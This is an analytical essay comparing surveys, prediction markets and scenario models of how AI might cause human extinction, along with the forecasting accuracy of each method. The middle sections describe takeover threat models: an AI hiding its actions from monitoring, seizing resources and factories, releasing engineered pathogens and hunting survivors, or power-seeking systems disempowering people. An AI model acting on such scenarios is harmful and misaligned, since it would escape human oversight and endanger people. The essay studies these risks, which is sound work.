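After the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk and had them work on the subject for eight weeks. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven were domain experts worried about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues.

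The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

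The worried participants and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, at least at the mental work. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill every human, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

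The two groups differed much less when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The groups therefore disagree much more about when such harm will come than about whether it will.

This could affect pathway shares. A sceptic who has to explain an extinction before 2100 may think of a sudden surprise such as a pathogen, because she expects AI to remain under human control for centuries. With no deadline, she might think of slow displacement instead. Dropping a market's closing date could therefore shift probability from the pandemic to monopolisation, even if nobody's view of AI changed. Nobody has tested this, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the participants' different stories of how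 AI goes wrong as a subject for future work. It reports that members of each group disagreed among themselves about which dangers were most likely.

The specific disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. A commenter on the institute's summary argued that the worried side needs longer arguments because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it will happen. Another commenter agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

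### Surveys of thousands of researchers

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, most of whom don't specialise in risk. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and used almost the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 rounds. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, based on 1,321 answers (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

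Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The mean had risen by only about two points, so the doubled median probably overstates how much opinion had changed. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few respondents near the middle change their answers. Across the three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%.

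None of these figures is an estimate of the probability of extinction. A researcher who expects AI systems to rule over a healthy but permanently powerless humanity would give a high probability. That kind of disempowerment may also be the most likely result if AI systems gradually push people aside without killing them, so the survey question includes outcomes that the pathway market leaves out.

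### The figures side by side

Where a cell gives two figures, the first belongs to the first group named in the row.

| Source | Date | Who answered | Condition | Quantity measured | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendiukhov's market | 2026 | Manifold traders | AI kills everyone | Pathway share | Slow squeeze first, pandemic second |
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | 75 AI safety and governance researchers | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Share of each scenario | Medians 10–12.5%; "other" 20% |
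| Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | None | AI causes extinction (population below 5,000) by 2100 | Medians 0.38%; 3% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 76 forecasters | None | AI causes extinction (population below 5,000) by 2100 | 2% |
| Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | None | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Medians 2.13%; 12% |
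| Expert panel, via Insider.gr | Spring 2026 | Superforecasters; AI experts | None | AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | Medians 2.4%; 5% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | April–May 2023 | 11 sceptics; 11 worried experts | None | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Medians 0.12%; 20% |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | None | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%; mean 16.2% |
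| AI Impacts, via Portfolio | December 2024 | AI researchers | None | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%; mean 18.3% |
| Delphi study, via Axios | 2026 | 272 AI experts | Reasonable precautions | AI-enabled weapons or mass harm cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2030 | 12% |

Only Clarke's survey resembles the pathway market, and it differs in both its condition and its categories. The tournament's extinction figures are comparable with the Metaculus forecast because both use the same threshold and date. The tournament's catastrophe figures are roughly comparable with those of the 2026 panel, and the two AI Impacts rows are roughly comparable with each other. The adversarial collaboration's figures match neither the extinction figures nor those from AI Impacts. Its definition is wider than extinction but would exclude an outcome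 in which eight billion people are alive but powerless, which AI Impacts' question includes. The Delphi figure isn't comparable with any other row.

Market prices of 5% to 10% on overall extinction risk match the medians of 5% and 10% from AI Impacts, and defenders of the markets cite this agreement with experts. But the AI Impacts question also counts disempowerment. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered extinction alone, and its medians were 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. If traders were pricing extinction alone, they were more pessimistic than either group.

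### How wording moves the answers

Small changes to a question can drastically alter estimates of unfamiliar risks. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed the format, apparently because they asked for odds instead of percentages or gave different example probabilities.

Experts' answers are steadier, but they also depend on how a question is framed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) notes that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the framing. The effect on forecasts of progress was larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50%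 chance of fully automating every occupation only by 2116. In the 2024 round, the two dates were 2042 and 2098. These gaps of more than 50 years are hard to explain, since an occupation is largely a set of tasks.

When a survey asks an open-ended question about AI concerns, few researchers may mention extinction. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This finding is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening.

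The tournament's background material may also have influenced the forecasts. It included seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One reader suspected that the experts had stayed close to that number, and a participant thought others had been reluctant to go above 10%, which the material presented as the pessimists' view. The experts' median of 3% for AI extinction fits the first suspicion, but people who had read the same literature independently might well have given the same answer.

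### Who answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, the median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI risk are often already worried about it. The wording also differed slightly, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the surveys.

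Surveys of experts select their respondents less visibly. AI Impacts sent its 2024 questionnaire to 19,874 addresses and heard back from about 10%. Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. But employees of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, and some of those employees are very worried. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about half. The interviewers approached people through their own contacts, so these views don't show what most employees think.

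The dates of the surveys also affect the comparison. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024, when 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Because the questions differ, the two figures can't show exactly how much opinion has changed, but the higher figure is a reason not to treat a two-year-old estimate of risk as current.

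### Medians, means and pathway shares

A minority with extreme views can shift the mean substantially but hardly affects the median, which is the middle answer. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the same responses gave a median risk of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. For total risk, the median describes a typical researcher, while the mean also reflects the sizeable minority who expect disaster.

Medians for pathways also need not sum to 100%. The six medians in Clarke and colleagues' survey total between 70% and 82.5%, so a reader who compared them with prices that sum to 100% would think the market was overestimating nearly every pathway. The six means are better figures to compare with prices. They total slightly over 100%, probably because respondents skipped scenarios they had thought about for less than an hour.

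But a simple mean of pathway shares also has a flaw, because it gives someone who thinks extinction almost impossible as much influence as someone who thinks it likely. Suppose one person puts AI extinction at 30% and the pandemic's share at 10%, while another puts them at 0.3% and 80%. The mean share is 45%. If a reader trusts the two people equally and averages their probabilities first, the result is

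(0.30 × 0.10 + 0.003 × 0.80) / (0.30 + 0.003) ≈ 11%

A reader who wants P(A | E) needs the second figure, because extinction would be strong evidence that the first person had understood AI better. The gap between worried and sceptical participants in Rosenberg's study was even wider than in this example, so the sceptics' views on pathways would hardly affect the result. To make this correction, a reader needs each person's estimate of total risk as well as their pathway shares. Clarke and colleagues published only the shares, and a Manifold price combines traders' opinions but doesn't show how likely each trader thinks extinction is.

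## How do the prices compare with scenario analyses?

Traders in Kendiukhov's market rank gradual resource monopolisation above an engineered pandemic, but the prices can't show why. A trader who thinks 30% is too high for the pandemic answer can only bet against it. A scenario analysis sets out the steps a pathway needs, so a critic can accept most of them and dispute the rest. For example, if an analysis says an AI would have to release a pathogen and then deal with survivors on remote islands, a critic can ask how it would deal with the survivors.

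### Reaching the last survivors

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team of three began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They did not consider whether an AI would try.

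Nuclear war did not meet the test for an extinction threat, because although the world's 12,000 or so warheads could cause a cataclysm, some people would probably survive. Ordinary climate change did not meet it either, since people could move towards the poles. But an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable if it arranged industrial-scale production of much more potent greenhouse gases and evaded international monitoring.

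The team judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, with the large reservation that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster could spare no more than about one person in 1.6 million if it were to bring the population below the 5,000-person threshold. The team thought a combination of designed pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help spread it around the world. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them by other means.

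According to the team, an AI could succeed by any method only if it had the goal of causing extinction, controlled the physical systems involved, could win people's help and hide its actions, and could keep operating without people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems.

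The fourth requirement makes the market's two leading answers less distinct. An AI that can keep operating after a pandemic must already have its own electricity, factories and repair crews, so it has probably taken over much of the economy before it releases a pathogen. The study doesn't show which pathway is more likely, because it didn't examine slow economic displacement and gave no probabilities. It left out probabilities because the team doubted that such forecasts were useful for policy.

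### When defences improve too

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its "race" ending, the United States puts beating China ahead of safety, and an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. For about three months it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining people are in the way and releases biological weapons in major cities, killing most people within hours. It sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines.

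The drones address the problem of isolated communities that RAND raised. In the story, the AI takes the land first and uses a pathogen afterwards, so the story could count towards either of the market's two leading answers.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that only one side benefits from progress in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet people's defences against disease stay roughly where they are today. He estimates that better air filtering could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, instant warnings to infected people by three, and stronger immune systems by one and a half. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. He also argues that if the world's leading AI can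 build factories across the prairies by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to install sensors and filters in buildings.

Buterin argues that a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, though he doesn't claim that people would win such a conflict easily. His defences depend on three conditions: local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack all their systems at once, and it doesn't control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

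Buterin proposed that everyone should have a personal AI loyal to them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario, replied in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the scenario's race ending, humanity never works out how to make AI loyal. If he is right, the second-best AI may not defend anyone.

The dispute therefore depends on how far ahead the leading AI is and whether the other AIs side with people. Buterin's objection is strong against an AI that attacks while rivals of similar ability still protect people. It is much weaker if AI systems have already taken over energy, security and the media, because then none of his three conditions holds. A slow squeeze could make a successful pandemic more likely, which is a reason not to treat the two answers as competing. Even if defences against pathogens were good, an AI could try another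 method.

### An economy that no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for the slow pathway. It starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, mainly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national income and pay for labour about 60%. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

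AI could end this dependence. A company that lets AI do the work and make the decisions may outcompete one that waits for human approval. Workers who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it, which speeds up the change. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can neglect its citizens, as some oil states do, and automated police won't refuse its orders.

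Changes in one area then make the others worse. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules and on persuading the public to accept them. Remedies can also backfire: if the state pays everyone an income because jobs have disappeared, people come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. All of this can happen without any AI seeking power, as long as firms and governments follow their usual incentives.

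Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities in a rich economy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive is no longer profitable. A household that spends a fifth of its income on food would be unable to buy the same food if its income rose by half but food prices rose tenfold.

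Many of the early steps would be visible. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income and the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make. Labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a steep fall would be evidence that the process had begun. They also list conditional prediction markets among the tools that might help people anticipate trouble.

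### From poverty to extinction

The argument is weakest on extinction, which is the market's subject. It is about permanent loss of control, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies, and they say only that extinction could plausibly follow. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a similar sequence as a flowchart, in which widespread use of AI displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive. But people who can't afford food may still grow it, steal it or receive it as charity. The isolated communities that might escape a pandemic buy little from the world economy. They would die out only if something took their land or ruined their surroundings.

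Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in a 2024 essay that there is a 50% chance humanity will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out from pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of them. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of these cases. If his 50% is an absolute probability, all other outcomes, including survival, share the remaining 50%. The slow pathway would then make up at least half of the extinction risk he sees, so it would be the leading answer in a market that matched his estimates. But "slow" here may mean little more than a decade, and a market's creator might count a war over resources under a different answer.

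Critch's view also conflicts with that of Vermeer, who says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer thinks an AI would have to produce the dangerous greenhouse gases on purpose and conceal the work, while Critch thinks heavy industry could make the planet unlivable without anyone intending it, once industry no longer needed living people. RAND's analysis suggests that industry on a large enough scale could do this. It doesn't show how likely an AI-run economy would be to choose processes that would make the planet unlivable, or to let the damage continue when it could avoid it with few resources.

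Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to an earlier part of the chain. He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, people head towards catastrophe without organising, striking or changing their minds, which fits poorly with the history of technology. People also respond to what they expect. Customers who think a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who think AI is about to displace them may revolt long before it does. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

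The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that competition punishes any company or country that holds back, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Those explanations are more convincing for the late stages than for the early ones, when the police and the voters are still human. However, resistance wouldn't necessarily make people safer. A violent conflict over AI could end in nuclear war, which would shift probability from the slow squeeze to another answer in the market, so the total risk would fall by less than the risk of the slow squeeze.

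Another objection is that people could own the AI companies and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example supports relative disempowerment but is weak evidence for extinction, since the aristocrats didn't starve.

### Multiplying six steps

Some analysts attach a number to each step. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides one argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. As in the chain of Metaculus questions, the chance of the whole argument is a product of conditional probabilities:

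P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
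| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Raising the probability of the third step from 40% to 80%, with the others unchanged, would increase the total from 5.1% to 10.3%. Raising the last step to 100% would increase it only to 5.4%. Debate is therefore most useful on the steps whose probabilities could change the most. Small changes in the same direction can also have a large combined effect. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points higher and the last were 100%, the total would be 12.7%. If all six were ten points lower, it would be 1.6%.

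Carlsmith reports that his low and high guesses gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Estimates from other people who applied his framework differed by a factor of about a million, according to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy.

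Carlsmith lists several ways such a calculation can mislead. People may fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so every extra step lowers the answer. And the conclusion can be true even if a step is false, so the product is a lower bound. As a partial check, he recast the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this proves little, since he already had the first answer in mind.

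The total doesn't show which pathway should have the higher price, because the fifth step doesn't specify how AI systems would disempower people. They could use a pathogen or deliberately seize resources. The calculation also excludes Kulveit's version of the slow pathway, in which no AI seeks power.

### A tree of catastrophes

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to cover every kind of AI catastrophe. It estimates a 12% chance of existential catastrophe if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. About 6 percentage points come from loss of control over an AI system, and the other 6 from cases in which people keep control but AI worsens another danger, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

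The calculation starts with May 2023 forecasts for the first two questions in the Metaculus chain, a 38% chance that a tenth of humanity dies and a 46% chance that AI is the cause if that happens. Their product is about 17%. Dividing that by a 65% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 gives 26%, the assumed probability of an AI catastrophe if such AI arrives.

A tree then divides these catastrophes by four yes/no factors: intense competition, fast progress beyond human ability, one dominant AI system, and AI with the wrong goals. The branch where all four are true gets

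0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 12.6%

of the catastrophes. There are sixteen branches. For each, the model estimates how often the catastrophe involves loss of control and how often humanity never recovers. Added together, 22% of AI catastrophes are unrecoverable and involve loss of control, and another 23% are unrecoverable without it. Multiplying each by 26% gives the two 6% figures.

Changing a number inside the tree usually matters less than changing one step in Carlsmith's chain. Raising the chance of wrong goals in that branch from 70% to 90% would move only 3.6% of the catastrophes to it from the neighbouring branch. But the starting figure of 26% multiplies everything. Replacing the 46% figure for AI as the cause with the later Metaculus figure of 27% lowers the total from 12% to about 7%.

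The division by 65% is also doubtful, because it assumes that no AI catastrophe happens in a world without general intelligence by 2070. If a fifth of the catastrophes came from such worlds, the 12% would be about 9%. Nor is the model's 12% comparable with the 12% risk of existential catastrophe from AI that Metaculus forecasts imply, though the essay presents the match as reassuring. Only the model's figure assumes that general intelligence arrives. Dividing the Metaculus figure by 65% as well raises it to about 18%, so the two no longer match closely. They also aren't independent, because the model takes its starting figure from Metaculus.

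Like the scenarios in Clarke's survey, the model's two halves don't match the market's answers, because either half could involve a pathogen. The model also gives 60% to "slow takeoff", which readers could mistake for support for the slow squeeze. But "slow takeoff" means that AI improves slowly, and an AI that took decades to become powerful could still kill everyone in a week.

### Does the slow pathway belong first?

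None of these analyses estimates each pathway's share of extinction risk, but they help show what a trader would have to believe to rank gradual disempowerment first. Its share depends on how likely it is to happen and how often it would then end in extinction. If it killed everyone one time in ten, and a pathogen attack by an AI did so one time in two, disempowerment would have to be five times as likely as an attack for their shares to be equal. Someone persuaded by *Gradual Disempowerment* might accept that ratio. But *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly gives evidence about how likely disempowerment is, and Critch's estimate of what would follow is an opinion, not the result of a model. The case for ranking gradual disempowerment first is therefore weaker than the case for worrying about it.

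A pathway can also be easy to describe without being likely. Most people have seen machines replace workers, rents outpace wages and companies lobby governments, so they can imagine these pressures gradually growing until humans die out. Their experience is some evidence for the early steps, but not for extinction itself, because these pressures have never caused it before.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that adding detail to a story can make it seem more probable, even though the added detail can only make it less probable. They described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman named this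 error the conjunction fallacy.

Experienced forecasters made this error too. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professionals how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher estimates, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. People make the error less often when they estimate counts, such as how many of 100 women like Linda would be bank tellers and how many would be feminist bank tellers.

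*AI 2027* could have the same effect. Extinction by a pathogen that a single AI releases in mid-2030, followed by drones, must be less likely than extinction by pathogen in general, yet the detailed version may convince more people because it explains how the survivors die. Kulveit's argument has the same advantage because each loss of influence helps explain the next. Traders who have read only one of these works may give its pathway too much weight. Traders may also prefer a slow pathway because its warning signs would let them resell at a profit.

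Carlsmith has the opposite concern about long chains of events. Several plausible events in a row make a persuasive story, but the estimated probability falls when a reader has to estimate each one and multiply. The same pathway could therefore look likely in *Gradual Disempowerment* and unlikely in a table like Carlsmith's. A researcher could measure the difference by giving one group of forecasters only the words "gradual resource monopolisation", a second group a full story of how it happens, and a third group the steps to multiply. The second and third groups would estimate the same sequence of events, and neither group's estimate should be higher than the first group's, because the first group's wording also covers every other version of the pathway.

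## Which of these methods has a record of accuracy?

No method has a record of predicting how AI would cause human extinction, because that has never happened. Researchers have measured how well markets, experts and AI systems predict elections, sports results, prices and scores on AI tests, usually no more than a few years ahead. Whether these methods would be as accurate about extinction pathways depends on what made them accurate on those other questions.

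### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, those she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on. The Brier score measures how close each forecast came to the outcome. For a forecast *f*, and an outcome *o* that is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

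A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose five of ten events happen. One forecaster gave all ten a 50% chance. Another gave 80% to five events, four of which happened, and 20% to the other five, one of which happened. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores

(8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16

because she could partly tell the events apart. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of knowledge. Someone who knew nothing about AI could price each of five pathways at 20% and still be calibrated, since exactly one answer in five would turn out to be right.

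Very small probabilities are hard to test by either measure. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. If humanity survives, those forecasts will score 0.00001 and 0.0009, both almost perfect. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need many similar risks. A hundred independent 3% risks have a 5% chance of all passing without a disaster, compared with 68% for a hundred 0.38% risks, but extinction can happen only once. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours that his field doesn't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

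### Play money against real money

Manifold's use of play money is probably not the main reason to doubt its pathway prices. *Calibration City*, by the pseudonymous developer wasabipesto, linked 931 markets that asked the same questions on Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus (counting Metaculus questions as markets). Kalshi led by a few per cent, and Manifold did badly enough that its co-founder Austin Chen said he was "slightly peeved" at its ranking, but no site was best on every topic. A month before closing, 62% of the markets were within 30 points of the right answer, a Brier score of 0.09 or lower.

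Hypermind, another play-money site, did better. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) gives it a Brier score of 0.119 across 1,141 markets, measured halfway through each market's life. Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151 after an adjustment for their different mix of topics. Hypermind published the report itself. The three sites mostly ran different questions in different years, so Servan-Schreiber claims only that Hypermind's accuracy is in the same range as that of the other two.

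Hypermind's traders all start with the same amount of play money and can get more only by forecasting well, so bad forecasters lose influence, but only when questions settle. Hypermind's result is therefore evidence for play money combined with regular feedback, and the pathway market doesn't have regular feedback.

Questions with several possible answers are also harder. In 84% of Hypermind's two-answer markets, the correct answer was the favourite for more than half of the market's life. The same was true of only 68% of markets with three or more answers, as a pathway market would have. So the leading answer is often wrong, even on a site with a good record.

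### Distant events and small markets

Prices become less reliable further from the event. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each subject and time horizon, Le compared the price *p* with the probability *P* that fitted the actual outcomes:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, prices match how often events happen. If *b* is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, *b* averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 when closing was more than a month away.

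The average combines subjects that differ widely. More than a month ahead, *b* was 1.73 for politics, 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment. Leaving *a* aside, a price of 30 cents would then correspond to a probability of 19% in politics, 27% in finance and 31% in entertainment. To correct a 30% price on "engineered pandemic", a reader would have to know which of these subjects extinction most resembles. Le's model doesn't help with this, because it predicted poorly for subjects left out of the data.

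Le also excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents, so the study covers the range where the leading pathway shares would fall, but not a price of 1% or 2% on extinction itself. Its longest category for the time between a trade and the outcome is "more than a month". Kalshi's trades in the data begin in July 2021, so none can have been made more than four and a half years before the outcome. Manifold is about five years old, so it can't have a record on ten-year forecasts either, let alone on markets that run until 2100.

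For Manifold, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares prices three days after a market opened, halfway through, and three days before it settled. Early prices were about eight points too high on average, and the error shrank to about one point by the end. The analysis also calculates a skill score,

skill = 1 − Brier score / [*r* × (1 − *r*)]

where *r* is the fraction of the questions that resolved YES. A score of zero means that the prices were no better than giving every question the probability *r*. In 464 markets on AI safety, skill was 0.11 at the early reading, 0.28 halfway and 0.66 near the end. Across all topics, markets that lasted about a year had almost no skill in their first few days. Much of a market's accuracy thus comes from news that arrives before it settles, and on pathways the decisive news would be the extinction.

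Accuracy also rose with trading volume up to about Ṁ10,000, and most of the improvement came with the first Ṁ1,000. The companion market on responsible organisations had Ṁ496 of trading across all thirteen answers. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) also argues that markets become more accurate with more bettors, both in theory and in practice.

The Manifold figures are provisional. A commenter pointed out that the analysis had left out short-lived markets and those with fewer than three traders, which nobody could have identified in advance. The author agreed and planned to withdraw the post. A good part of the early overpricing probably also comes from more than 6,000 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved YES. Le also left out markets with fewer than ten trades, but likewise found, in a much larger dataset, that prices are less reliable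 long before a market resolves.

One of Le's findings is weak evidence against weighting opinions by money. In Kalshi's political markets, prices in trades of more than 100 contracts were further from the actual frequencies of outcomes than prices in single-contract trades. Polymarket showed no robust difference. Neither result supports the hope that the people who stake the most on a pathway know the most about it.

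### A market with something to find out

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. On May 20, a Manifold user who knew about the plan gave traders advance warning by opening a market on whether a prominent statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month.

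Manifold Markets' *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted* reports that traders with no information then pushed the price from 50% down to 10%. A well-known user kept buying YES. On May 23, another user, who had seen the statement, its signatories and its release date, told two others, and all three bought heavily. People who knew nothing about the statement noticed who was buying and worked out that something was coming.

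The price was still a poor guide to the date. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheap shares. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that some traders had inside information, but he misjudged the timing, bet against a May release and lost mana. On the morning of May 30 the price was 59%. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who had signed the statement, refreshed the web page until the statement appeared, then bought YES shares until the price reached 92%, about 24 minutes before the Center announced the statement on Twitter.

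The market worked as well as it did because the answer was already in a document that dozens of people had read, and anyone who had seen it could make a profit within ten days. No such document exists for an extinction pathway. Employees of an AI company might know that an unreleased model is good at designing pathogens, and their purchases would carry some information. But they would know only about an early step, and would still have to guess whether anyone would use the model to attack, whether defences would fail and whether remote communities would survive. Other traders would also find it hard to tell whether a purchase was based on inside knowledge or a strong opinion, since no document would ever be released to show which it was.

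### What the tournament has shown so far

Experts and superforecasters have a partial record from the 2022 Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

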